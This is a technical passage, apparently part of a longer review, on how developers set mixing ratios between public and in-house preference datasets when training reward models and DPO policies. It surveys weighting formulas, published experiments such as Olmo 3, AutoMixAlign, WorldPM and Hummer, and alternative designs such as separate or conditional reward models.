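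This may help to explain the 70B result. Ivison and colleagues found that longer training against the 70B UltraFeedback model kept raising AlpacaEval 2 scores but eventually lowered GSM8K scores, and that a weaker drift penalty had a similar effect. The policy from the 70B mixture shows the same combination, as if it had been optimised more strongly, which wider score gaps would cause at the same β. But the team did not report the gaps and found PPO fairly insensitive to the range of a reward model's scores, so this explanation is only a possibility.

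The choice of benchmark adds another uncertainty. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for two scalar reward models based on Gemma 2 27B, one from Skywork and one from DeepSeek. Skywork's scores higher on RewardBench (94.1 against 81.7), but DeepSeek's scores higher on a test of human votes (68.3 against 56.6). The two models differ in more than their data, but a developer who compared mixtures only on RewardBench could easily choose one that users like less.

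### No test with private data

All these experiments used pairs that anyone can download. The closest substitutes for in-house data are the Tulu, counselling and OpenGenAlign pairs, which researchers built for their own purposes before testing them in mixtures. Language models labelled all three, although professional therapists agreed with about 88% of a sample of the counselling labels and human annotators agreed with 81% of OpenGenAlign's. A company's annotators would follow its own guidelines, so their labels could conflict with public ones in ways that the labels in these datasets don't.

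Public datasets also tend to resemble one another. Many contain responses from the same few model families, often judged by GPT-4 or a successor. That probably makes them easier to combine with each other than with a private collection of comparisons between versions of one company's unreleased model. Of the three substitutes, the Tulu mix is the only one whose reward models a team used to train policies.

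The two specialist datasets are also much smaller than Meta's, with about 34,000 pairs each compared with 1.4 million. Outside data is more likely to hurt when a developer already has plenty of its own, so finding no clear loss at 34,000 pairs is weak evidence about a collection forty times as large. Independent researchers can't run the experiment at that scale, but a company could run it and publish the reward model's accuracy with and without public data while keeping all its in-house pairs private.

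## How mixing ratios are chosen

Many teams mix public and in-house pairs in proportion to the size of each dataset, or try several ratios and keep the best. Researchers have also proposed algorithms that adjust the ratio during training, but tested them on policies trained with DPO, not on reward models.

### The weighted objective

Write Lᵢ for the average loss on source i. Training on k sources minimises

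total loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ,

where the weights w add up to 1. A developer can raise a source's weight by sampling it more often or by multiplying its loss. If source i supplies a share pᵢ of the training examples and has a loss weight of λᵢ, then

wᵢ = pᵢ × λᵢ.

If two set-ups have the same product of sampling share and loss weight for each source, they have the same expected gradient, but they can still train differently. Suppose a developer has 100,000 in-house pairs and 300,000 public ones, wants each source to count for half, and trains on 400,000 examples. The developer can sample 200,000 examples from each source, which uses every in-house pair twice and leaves out a third of the public pairs. Alternatively, the developer can use every pair once and multiply in-house losses by 2 and public losses by 2/3.

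Loss weights make each training step noisier, because a few examples in the batch carry much of the weight. If individual gradients vary equally in all sources, the variance of a batch's gradient is roughly proportional to

w₁²/p₁ + w₂²/p₂ + … + wₖ²/pₖ.

The sum is 1 when the shares match the weights, as they do with sampling. With loss weights, the sum in the example is 1.33, so the developer would need batches a third larger to get the same precision.

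Sampling has a different drawback because it repeats pairs. The second time a pair comes up, the model has already partly learned it, so the gradient is smaller and the model learns less than it would from a fresh pair. Repeated passes also let the model memorise individual pairs, including mislabelled ones. Meta limited its Llama 2 reward models to a single pass for this reason. Loss weights avoid the second pass, but a wrong in-house label still has twice the effect it would have without them.

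### Shares based on dataset size

The simplest rule is to pool everything, so that each source's share is proportional to its size. Another is to give every source an equal share. Both are special cases of

pᵢ = nᵢᵃ / (n₁ᵃ + n₂ᵃ + … + nₖᵃ),

where nᵢ is the number of pairs in source i. An exponent a of 1 gives pooling and 0 gives equal shares. Values in between shrink the large sources without making them all equal, and 0.5 makes shares proportional to the square root of size.

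The table applies these rules to the seven public datasets Meta listed for Llama 2. The shares are hypothetical, since Meta set different ratios for each of its two reward models. The last two columns show how often each pair would appear on average in a run of 1.5 million examples, the size of the whole pool.

| Dataset | Pooled | Square root | Equal | Uses per pair, square root | Uses per pair, equal |
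|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 69.1% | 39.7% | 14.3% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| OpenAI Summarize | 11.8% | 16.4% | 14.3% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 8.1% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5.0% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 2.9% | 8.2% | 14.3% | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 2.2% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 0.9% | 4.5% | 14.3% | 5.1 | 16.1 |

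Pooling would train the reward model mostly to judge technical answers. Equal shares would use each harmlessness pair about five times and each WebGPT pair 16 times, while most Stack Exchange pairs would go unused. Weighting the loss to give each dataset equal weight would avoid the repetition, but by the formula above it would make the gradient variance nearly five times as large. A developer could also shorten the run until no pair repeats, which at equal shares would leave 93,000 examples, or 6% of the pool.

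Some methods for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from raw text, limit repetition directly. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) compares pooled and equal mixtures with UniMax, which keeps shares as even as possible without making more than a set number of passes over any source. The paper set the cap at one pass for the smaller of two training budgets and two passes for the larger. Applied to the Llama 2 datasets with a cap of two passes, UniMax would give Stack Exchange 38% and Anthropic Harmless 6%, close to the square-root shares.

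These rules are based only on how many pairs a source has, not on whether the pairs help. Equal shares also depend on what counts as a source. Meta's list has two entries from Anthropic, which together would get 29%. If Meta had listed them as one dataset, HH-RLHF, they would get 17%. Pooling can leave in-house data with a small share of the mix. If a developer pooled 100,000 of its own pairs with all 1.5 million public pairs, the in-house share would be 6%. The square-root rule, applied to each collection as a whole, would raise it to 21%.

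### Searching by trial

The alternative is to choose a ratio by training on several mixtures and comparing the results. With two sources, varying the shares in steps of 10% gives 11 mixtures, the number Anthropic tried for helpfulness and harmlessness. With three sources there are 66, and with seven there are 8,008. Training on that many is impractical, so a simpler search keeps all the in-house pairs and varies only the total amount of public data. With 100,000 in-house pairs, public shares of 10%, 25% and 50% mean adding about 11,000, 33,000 and 100,000 public pairs.

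Searching with smaller models takes less compute but can pick the wrong ratio, because the effect of a mixture can change with model size, as it did in both Anthropic's and the Allen Institute's experiments. A developer who searches with a small model should therefore compare the last few candidates again at full size.

Each candidate ratio needs a separate held-out test for every source and for every important kind of in-house pair. If accuracy rises on public pairs but stays flat on in-house ones, the reward model has learned the public labels without improving at its intended task.

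The developer also needs a rule for trading one objective against another, and should write it down before seeing the results. Suppose that raising the share of public harmlessness pairs from 10% to 30% improves safety accuracy by 3 points and lowers helpfulness accuracy by 2. The developer would accept the change under a plain average, but not under a rule that counts helpfulness twice or one that limits the drop in helpfulness to 1 point. The right rule depends on what the assistant is for, so it can't be determined from the data.

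When a developer tests many mixtures and picks the one with the best score, that score also overstates how good the mixture is. If ten equally good mixtures were tested on the same 1,000 pairs, the top one would beat their average by about 1.6 points through luck alone, according to the earlier rule of thumb for paired comparisons. The developer can get an unbiased estimate by testing the chosen mixture on a second test set, used only after the search is over.

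### Olmo 3's mixture tests

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's open language models, describes a search of this kind in unusual detail. The team used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model on different mixes of prompt types, such as code, mathematics and safety. In many of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a very small one wrote the rejected response. The data in each category therefore differed mainly in its prompts, and labelling standards varied much less than they do when a developer adds outside data.

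The base mixture was a random sample of 100,000 examples from the whole prompt pool. The report calls it near-uniform because every prompt had about the same chance of selection, which makes it closer to pooling than to equal shares. The one exception was WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, whose prompts the team capped at 35%. The team then removed one kind of prompt at a time. In a second set of tests, it combined 50,000 examples from the base mixture with 50,000 of a single kind. The table shows most of the results, with the average taken over nine benchmarks.

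| Mixture | Average | HumanEval (code) | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.1 | 70.0 | 56.2 | 29.8 |
| Base mixture | 54.3 | 68.5 | 67.3 | 45.4 |
| Without code | 53.6 | 65.9 | 67.9 | 40.6 |
| Without mathematics | 54.4 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 42.9 |
| Without safety | 51.0 | 51.0 | 67.3 | 35.4 |
| Without instruction following | 50.3 | 48.3 | 66.3 | 34.8 |
| Without miscellaneous prompts | 48.3 | 38.6 | 65.3 | 31.2 |
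| Half code | 51.1 | 51.7 | 65.9 | 36.3 |
| Half mathematics | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.4 | 42.6 |
| Half chat | 53.0 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 44.7 |

Adding code prompts lowered the HumanEval score by 17 points. Adding mathematics prompts did not raise the MATH score, and removing mathematics prompts barely changed it. Developers therefore can't assume that adding more prompts about a skill will improve it.

The half-and-half tests replace half of the base mixture, so part of each loss may come from the data that was removed. Removing safety prompts lowered the HumanEval score about as much as raising the share of code prompts did, though there is no obvious reason safety prompts would improve programming. HumanEval and AlpacaEval 2 scores also fell together in several unrelated rows, and they account for about four fifths of the worst mixture's loss. A shared side effect, such as a change in how the model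 formats its answers, may explain more of the pattern than the subject of the prompts does.

The amount of data mattered as well as the ratio. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on a set of logic puzzles improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still rising at that point. The team therefore searched for the best ratio with the total number of pairs fixed and tuned that total separately, because changing both at once would have made it impossible to tell their effects apart.

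The team wrote nine candidate mixtures by hand, guided by these results and its own judgement, and chose among them by testing. The hand-made mixtures did better than random sampling. The final dataset of about 260,000 pairs is 16% code, 16% precise instruction following, 13% science, 12% WildChat, 10% mathematics and 10% safety, with smaller groups making up the rest. To save money on a version of the model that writes long chains of reasoning, the team tested only the three best prompt distributions from this search.

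*Olmo 3* also reports a gain from combining two ways of making preference pairs. The average benchmark score was 57.6 with pairs from large and small Qwen models, 57.4 with pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and 60.4 with both. About two thirds of the improvement over the Qwen pairs came from a single reasoning benchmark, so the benefit was less general than the average implies.

### AutoMixAlign

An algorithm could replace the hand-made candidates by changing the ratio while the model trains. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, propose one for DPO. It tries to make one general model as good on each dataset as a specialist trained on that dataset alone:

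1. Train one specialist model on each dataset, and record its loss on every pair in that dataset.
2. Start training the general model with equal weights on all datasets.
3. For each pair in a batch, subtract the specialist's loss from the general model's. If the result is negative, count it as zero. This is the clipped excess loss.
4. Average the excess within each dataset, and raise the weight of the datasets where it is largest.
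5. Update the general model to reduce the excess loss, and return to step 3.

In the simpler version, each dataset's new weight is its old weight multiplied by e^(average excess), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose two datasets start at 0.5 each, with average excesses of 0.3 and 0.1. Their weights become 0.55 and 0.45. If the gap stayed the same for ten steps, they would reach 0.88 and 0.12. The algorithm then reserves 10% of the total weight and splits it equally among the datasets so that none disappears.

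Using excess loss instead of raw loss matters when labels are noisy. If a quarter of a dataset's labels are flipped at random, no model can get its average loss on fresh pairs below about 0.56. An algorithm that weighted datasets by raw loss would keep giving this one more weight even when the model had nothing left to learn from it. Subtracting the specialist's loss removes most of this unavoidable loss. However, each specialist's loss is measured on the same pairs it trained on for three passes. If a specialist memorised wrong labels, the general model could match its loss only by memorising them too.

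Corrado and colleagues tried two versions, reweighting and resampling. Reweighting samples equally from every dataset and changes the loss weights, while resampling changes how often it samples from each. The table compares both versions' average benchmark scores with those from pooling and equal shares. All the models started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Datasets | Before DPO | Pooled | Equal shares | Reweighting | Resampling |
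|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes, code | 36.1 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.8 | 40.2 |
| UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF | 31.9 | 49.4 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Arena votes, code, PKU-SafeRLHF | 39.2 | 51.0 | 45.0 | 54.4 | 53.2 |

Neither equal shares nor pooling was reliable. Equal shares beat pooling by almost 4 points in the second set-up and lost by 6 in the third. The adaptive versions did better every time. The paper's headline gain of 9.42 points is reweighting's lead over equal shares in the third set-up, where its lead over pooling was 3.4 points. In the helpfulness and harmlessness set-up, which is closest to a reward model developer's problem, the better adaptive version beat equal shares by only 0.6 points. That difference could easily be chance, because only one model was trained per method.

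Much of the gain may also come from the clipped loss rather than the ratios. In the third set-up, Corrado and colleagues ran both versions with the clipped loss but fixed the weights at equal shares. These runs averaged 52.6 and 52.1, over 7 points more than ordinary training with equal shares. Adapting the weights added another 1 to 2 points. Clipping stops training on a pair once the general model matches the specialist, which works like early stopping for each pair separately.

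Another of their experiments shows that sampling and loss weights can give different results in practice. They combined 10,000 safety pairs with ten copies of a 250-pair coding dataset and treated each copy as a separate task. The reweighting version drew equally from all 11 tasks, so one pass included only about 1,100 safety pairs. Loss weights couldn't make up for the pairs left out of training, and at most 90% of this version's responses were non-toxic. The resampling version quickly drew more safety pairs and reached almost 100%.

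The method takes about twice as much compute as one ordinary run, because the specialists together need as many updates as the general model. This is still much less than training on a grid of ratios. But the method is poorly suited to mixing in public data, because it is designed to make the model fit every dataset well. If the general model fits Anthropic's harmlessness labels badly because they contradict the in-house guidelines, the algorithm gives those labels more weight. A developer who wants public data only to improve in-house accuracy needs a rule that gives such labels less weight.

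### Choosing pairs within each source

A ratio treats all the pairs in a source alike. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead selected individual pairs from five public datasets to build a mixture called UltraMix. They first trained the same models with DPO on each dataset separately. For Llama 3.1 8B, the Tulu preference data gave the best average over 14 benchmarks, raising it from 50.1 to 54.0. A dataset of code comparisons barely changed the average, at 50.2, but gave the highest HumanEval score, 70.7 compared with 67.2 for the Tulu data. Dropping the code dataset would have lost the pairs that helped with programming, but including all of it might have hurt other skills.

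To choose pairs for UltraMix, the team had a language model label each prompt's subject, difficulty and quality, and had a reward model score both responses. In four of the datasets, the reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. UltraMix keeps pairs with well-written prompts from useful categories if the reward model agrees with the preference label, and leaves out redundant ones. Filtering on prompt quality alone or reward alone was not enough. UltraMix is 30% smaller than the Tulu data, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

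When a filter selects the pairs, nobody sets the ratio directly. If it keeps 80% of a 100,000-pair source and 20% of a 200,000-pair one, the mixture contains two pairs from the first source for every one from the second, whereas pooling all the data would have given one for every two. The ratio then depends on which pairs the filter scores highly, which is a particular concern when training a reward model. If an outside reward model does the scoring, pairs that follow unusual in-house guidelines might be the first removed. Djuhera and colleagues checked a second reward model and reached similar conclusions, but two public reward models may well reward the same qualities.

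### How much safety data is too much

In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of safety data and kept the rest of the mixture fixed. They combined about 260,000 general examples with 20,000 or 60,000 safety examples and trained two models with DPO. They then gave the models 10,000 difficult queries from their company's search app and measured safety as the percentage of responses that GPT-4 judged harmless.

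| Model | Safety examples | Share of mixture | Safe responses | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Before DPO | – | 53.8% | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20,000 | 7% | 70.9% | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60,000 | 19% | 77.6% | 59.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | Before DPO | – | 54.5% | 79.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20,000 | 7% | 69.9% | 79.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 60,000 | 19% | 76.6% | 71.0 |

The first 20,000 safety examples improved safety by 15 to 17 points with almost no loss in general scores. The next 40,000 added less than 7 points and lowered general scores by about 8 points. The safety examples were added without removing any general data, so missing general data can't explain the loss.

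The paper calls the resulting model "over safe", meaning that it refuses too much. But these figures are scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and code, so they don't directly measure how often the model refused harmless requests. They would fall if the model refused ordinary questions, but also if the extra training damaged it in some other way. The safety measure counts any harmless response, so it can't distinguish a refusal from a thoughtful answer.

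Tan and colleagues also found that different kinds of safety data stop helping at different points. Adding prompts with bad intent but no explicit danger words made little difference beyond about 3,000 examples. Adding prompts that mention dangerous things without bad intent kept improving safety on that kind of prompt, up to 100,000 examples. Using a single share for all safety data would hide this difference. The team attributes the difference to knowledge, since a model must have learned that a substance is illegal before it can answer carefully about it.

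The recommended recipe uses 14,000 safety examples, about 5% of the mixture. With it, both models reached 90% safe responses without lower general scores. But the recipe also changed the DPO loss, so the result doesn't show that 5% is the right share for ordinary DPO training.

### Ratios for reward models

These four projects all set ratios for DPO. Pooling can hurt DPO models much more than scalar reward models, so the best ratios for DPO may not suit a reward model trained on the same pairs. Corrado and colleagues list reward modelling as future work.

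No published study appears to test an algorithm for setting mixing ratios on a scalar reward model, or on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. The evidence for reward models consists of manual sweeps of the ratio, such as Anthropic's, and recipes published without their supporting experiments, such as Meta's.

*URPO* (2025) comes closest, but it trains one model to be both the policy and the judge. The paper varied the proportions of preference, reasoning and instruction data, and measured the model's judgement on RewardBench. Doubling the preference data relative to the reasoning data raised the score from 85.15 to 85.31, a difference well within chance. Training on preferences and reasoning problems together helped more than training on preferences alone. These results concern the balance between preference pairs and other kinds of training data, not how to divide the pairs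 between two sources.

Newer search methods could in principle be adapted to preference data. *DynamixSFT* (2025) adjusts the shares of instruction-tuning datasets, which contain example answers instead of comparisons, according to how much a single training step on each one helps. It needs no validation set, which saves effort but gives the developer no way to set in-house accuracy as the goal. *FastMix* (2026) uses validation data and trains one small model, alternately updating the model and the mixing ratio. It was tested on both pretraining and post-training.

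A developer could use held-out in-house pairs as the validation data. For one small training step of size η, the effect of a source's share on the validation loss is approximately

change in validation loss per unit of share = −η × (gradient on the source · gradient on the in-house pairs).

A source would gain weight when its gradient points the same way as the in-house gradient, and lose weight when it points the opposite way. This rule is closer to what a developer wants than matching a specialist on every dataset. But the signal may be very weak, since the two UltraFeedback objectives helped each other even though their gradients were almost perpendicular.

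## Alternatives to pooling the datasets

Pooling trains one reward model to give a single score, even if annotators applied different standards. Other designs keep the standards apart, for example by using separate models or successive stages of training. These designs can reduce the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness labels, but they also need additions such as a rule for combining two scores or a reliable tag on every prompt.

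### Two reward models and a rule for joining them

Meta's two reward models for Llama 2 had some training pairs in common, but each learned its own parameters. PPO needs a single reward, so Meta used only one of the two scores for each response. *Llama 2* gives the rule:

- Use the safety score if Meta has tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe responses, or if the safety score is below 0.15.
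- Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Meta converted the selected score s to log(s / (1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit, and then standardised the results. The table shows the rule applied to a response with a helpfulness score of 0.90.

| Prompt | Safety score | Score used | Reward before standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untagged | 0.60 | Helpfulness, 0.90 | 2.20 |
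| Untagged | 0.16 | Helpfulness, 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Untagged | 0.14 | Safety, 0.14 | −1.82 |
| Tagged | 0.60 | Safety, 0.60 | 0.41 |

On untagged prompts, a safety score of 0.60 gives no more reward than a score of 0.16, but lowering the score from 0.16 to 0.14 reduces the reward by 4 points. A small error in the safety score near the threshold can therefore change the reward a great deal.

On Meta's safety test, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of unsafe responses scored that low. If the safety model misses an unsafe response to a tagged prompt, the response still gets its safety score, though that score is too high. If the prompt is untagged, the response gets its helpfulness score, which may be high because the response complies with a harmful request.

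The opposite mistake is to give a good answer a very low reward. In Meta's safety data, about 44% of responses are unsafe. If the test has the same mix, the two percentages above imply that the rule wrongly flags about 5% of safe responses. At that rate, if only 1% of responses to everyday prompts were unsafe, about nine in ten flagged responses would be safe. The rule probably flags a smaller share of safe responses on everyday prompts, because adversarial prompts are harder to judge.

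Meta argued for two models on the grounds that a single one must both pick the better response and recognise adversarial prompts. With two models, the tag that selects between them does part of the second job, so it has to be accurate. For the smallest SmolLM2 models in Tanwar and Atanasova's experiments, the specialised reward models were about 6 points more accurate than the mixed one. If each specialist ranked only 30% of the other's pairs correctly, sending 15% of prompts to the wrong specialist would cancel that advantage. For the largest SmolLM2 model, where the advantage was about 1 point, sending 2% to the wrong specialist would cancel it.

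A second reward model also takes memory and slows training. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a family of open language models, gives this as a reason not to use one. Its PPO set-up already has four models of equal size: the policy, a frozen copy of it, the reward model and a critic that predicts future reward.

Meta trained a separate reward model for each of its two objectives, but it trained both models on a mix of public and in-house pairs. To keep the two sources separate, a developer would need a reward model for each source and a rule for when to use the public model's scores.

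### Public data first, in-house data last

A developer can also train one reward model on public pairs and then fine-tune it on in-house pairs. Both datasets are used to train all the model's parameters, but they never appear in the same batch.

Anthropic called the first stage preference model pretraining ("preference model" is another name for a reward model) and placed it between ordinary language model pretraining and fine-tuning. In the web data experiment described earlier, from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, the team fine-tuned on summary comparisons, a common-sense test and five ethics tests. With 500 or 5,000 fine-tuning pairs, large models that had gone through the extra stage were clearly more accurate on average than those that hadn't. The extra stage also often raised the accuracy they eventually reached with more data.

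Bai and colleagues used the same three stages for their HH-RLHF reward models, so their experiments on mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data started from models already trained on public votes.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team tried the idea on a much larger scale. For each of three forums, they first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs, treating the reply with more net votes as the chosen response. Stack Exchange gave the best results on all five benchmarks, including 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%. The team then trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs.

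The value of this extra data depended on the test. On adversarial pairs, where the worse response looked good but contained an error or missed the point, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On questions with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and code, the smallest model did not learn anything that carried over, while the largest improved on all six tests.

On tests of subjective preference, which used Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2's expert labels and GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness, more training data did not lower the loss at any model size and sometimes raised it. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Early in training, the model correctly ranked 82% of pairs in which the chosen response was longer, but only 57% of those in which it was shorter. Further training mostly improved accuracy on the second group, so the model relied less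 on length, but some of the test labels still favoured longer answers. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the 72B model generally did better than the 7B one, but more training data still didn't help. More forum votes are therefore unlikely to replace in-house labels that reflect matters of taste.

The first stage did help fine-tuning, even on some subjective tests. The table shows the 72B model's accuracy after fine-tuning on three public datasets, without and with WorldPM training. RLHFlow is a large collection of preference pairs.

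| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Hard chat (RewardBench) | 84.9 → 87.3 | 84.5 → 83.0 | 84.2 → 84.5 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

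Most gains shrank as the fine-tuning set grew, as expected from the research on negative transfer. Safety did not consistently improve. Mathematics and code did improve, whereas Ivison and colleagues suspected that Stack Exchange votes weakened their 70B reward model's reasoning when pooled with other data. But the two projects used different base models, so the order of training may not explain the difference.

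Fine-tuning can also undo gains from the first stage. WorldPM alone ranked about 90% of RM-Bench's chat pairs correctly. After fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, the 72B model ranked 79.5% correctly, slightly less than the 80.2% it reached without the first stage.

In a rare test with a company's private data, Wang and colleagues also trained two 72B reward models on Alibaba's in-house pairs, one of them starting from WorldPM, and used each to train a 32B policy. Starting from WorldPM raised the policy's scores on in-house tests from 56.6 to 64.5 for code, from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing, from 61.2 to 66.2 for instruction following, and by 1 to 2 points for mathematics and open questions. This is good evidence that public preference data can help a large developer, but it comes from only one pair of training runs, and the results are for policies, not for the reward models' accuracy on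 held-out in-house pairs. NVIDIA's comparison, described earlier, found no lasting advantage from starting with WorldPM.

This approach requires an additional training run on millions of pairs, unless the developer starts from a released model, as NVIDIA did. But the developer doesn't have to set a mixing ratio, and public pairs can't overwhelm a small in-house set.

### Telling one model which standard applies

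InternLM2 uses one reward model for every domain, with a system prompt at the start of each input that specifies the kind of preference to apply. The developers trained the model on up to 2.4 million preference pairs covering dialogue, poetry, summaries, code, mathematics and other domains. During PPO, they add the appropriate system prompt to the reward model's input but not to the policy's.

A conditional reward model takes a system prompt that indicates which standard to apply, supplying context that a pooled dataset hides. Distributional preference learning can flag responses on which the standards disagree, whereas a conditional reward model can give the same response a high score under one standard and a low score under another. In an ablation in the *InternLM2 Technical Report*, reward models trained on mixed data were more accurate with the system prompts than without them on several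 public datasets, including HH-RLHF.

InternLM2 also changed the loss so that easy pairs count less:

loss = −(1 − 2 × max(0, P − ½))² × log P,

where P is the predicted probability that the chosen response wins. For the earlier example with a score difference of 0.8, P is 0.69 and the loss falls from 0.37 to 0.14. If the model ranks the pair wrongly, P is 0.31 and the loss stays at 1.17. This should limit the influence of public pairs that are too easy to tell apart. But a mislabelled pair usually looks like a badly ranked one, so it keeps its full weight.

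The system prompt adds almost no compute, but the developer has to know which standard applies to each prompt, both in reward model training and during PPO. The model may also ignore the instruction if the rest of the input already shows which standard applies. In HH-RLHF, every red-teaming conversation has a harmlessness label and every request for help has a helpfulness label, so a reward model can fit these labels without learning how to judge the helpfulness of a reply to a red-teamer.

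Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested this problem directly. They used a version of HH-RLHF to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, so that each pair had a label for both objectives. They then varied how often the objective matched the type of conversation. All their reward models used fixed text representations from Llama 3 8B, with small networks trained on top:

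- The base model received the objective as an extra input.
- The multi-head model passed each response through a shared network and then through one of two output layers, one for each objective.
- The adversarial model added a classifier that tried to guess the objective from the shared network's output. Training penalised the shared network when the guess was right, to discourage it from encoding the type of conversation.

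The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs whose objective matched the conversation type and on pairs where it didn't.

| Matching pairs in training | Matched test: base | Multi-head | Adversarial | Mismatched test: base | Multi-head | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (original HH-RLHF) | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| 90% | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
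| 80% | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 50% | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |

With the original pairing, all three designs did only slightly better than chance on mismatched pairs, even though each was given the objective to apply. Replacing a tenth of the 30,000 training pairs with mismatched ones raised the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched pairs by 5 points without lowering its accuracy on matched ones. The architecture helped with mismatched pairs only when the training data included some.

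A developer who tags each pair as public or in-house could run into the same problem if all the public pairs come from red-teaming and all the in-house pairs come from ordinary chat. Asking in-house annotators to relabel a few thousand public pairs might help more than using a more elaborate model. But the mismatched labels here were synthetic and the underlying language model was frozen, so a fully trained reward model could behave differently.

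### Hummer's conflict score and hybrid sampling

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, propose a way to measure how much the objectives in a dataset compete. They train a reward model on the whole dataset, then fine-tune a separate copy on each objective and record how accuracy changes on the others. The score, Alignment Dimension Conflict, ignores gains and averages the squared losses:

conflict = average of min(0, accuracy after − accuracy before)².

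If training on helpfulness lowers harmlessness by 10 points and training on harmlessness lowers helpfulness by 8, the conflict score is the average of the squared losses, (100 + 64) / 2 = 82. HH-RLHF scored 85, which corresponds to a typical loss of about 9 points, and UltraFeedback scored 67. UltraFeedback's score is surprising because Bhandari and colleagues found that two of its objectives helped each other. However, they used DPO and tested only those two objectives, and the conflict score ignores gains, so it can't show when objectives help each other.

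To make a dataset with less conflict, the team used GPT-4 to sort UltraFeedback pairs into six categories: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. GPT-4 assigned each pair to the category in which the responses differed most. The resulting dataset, Hummer, scored 14. None of its categories is harmlessness, so it partly avoids the hardest conflict instead of resolving it.

Hybrid sampling then balances the categories. They start with equal shares, and every 128 training steps each share changes as follows:

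new share = old share + η × (average accuracy − accuracy on this category),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The shares are then rescaled to add up to 1. With η at 0.5 and two categories at 75% and 65% accuracy, the shares move from 50% each to 47.5% and 52.5%. For a reward model based on Llama 2 7B, hybrid sampling raised RewardBench accuracy from 68.6% to 71.5% and lowered the conflict score from 14 to 11.

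Unlike the ratio-setting algorithms tested with DPO, this one has been tested on a scalar reward model, but only to balance parts of a single public dataset. With noisier sources, it could fail in the same way as weighting by raw loss, by giving more and more weight to random label errors.

### Combining policies after training

Preference vectors postpone the combination until training is over. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, started from one base model and trained four policies with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. One learned to be helpful, one harmless, and the other two learned the reverse from flipped labels. Subtracting the parameters of each reversed policy from those of its counterpart gives a vector, and the final policy is

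base + a × (helpful − unhelpful) + b × (harmless − harmful).

A developer can change a and b within seconds, without retraining. But this method requires four training runs instead of one, and changes to the same parameters may interfere when added together.

The table gives GPT-4o's ratings for policies based on Llama 3.1 8B, with a and b both set to 1.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
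| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 |
| Reward Soup: average of two PPO policies, one per objective | 5.81 | 8.60 |
| Safe-RLHF: PPO for helpfulness with a limit on harm | 5.94 | 8.44 |
| BFPO: DPO with a joint ranking of both objectives | 5.42 | 5.94 |
| Safety-first DPO | 5.60 | 6.53 |

Preference vectors had the highest helpfulness rating with all three base models Liang and colleagues tested, but Reward Soup was rated more harmless with each. Safety-first DPO uses the helpfulness label when both responses are safe and the harmlessness label otherwise, which is similar to applying Meta's rule before training. Preference vectors scored higher than Safety-first DPO on both ratings with all three models. The experiment combined policies, and combining reward models this way might not work as well because PPO also depends on the size of their scores.

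### Comparisons with a tuned mixture

None of these projects' main results compares the new design with a pooled reward model whose mixing ratio was carefully tuned. Meta compared its two reward models with outside ones. The WorldPM baselines leave out the forum data. Even Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's simplest model receives the objective as an input. The preference vector baselines don't include ordinary DPO on pooled pairs.

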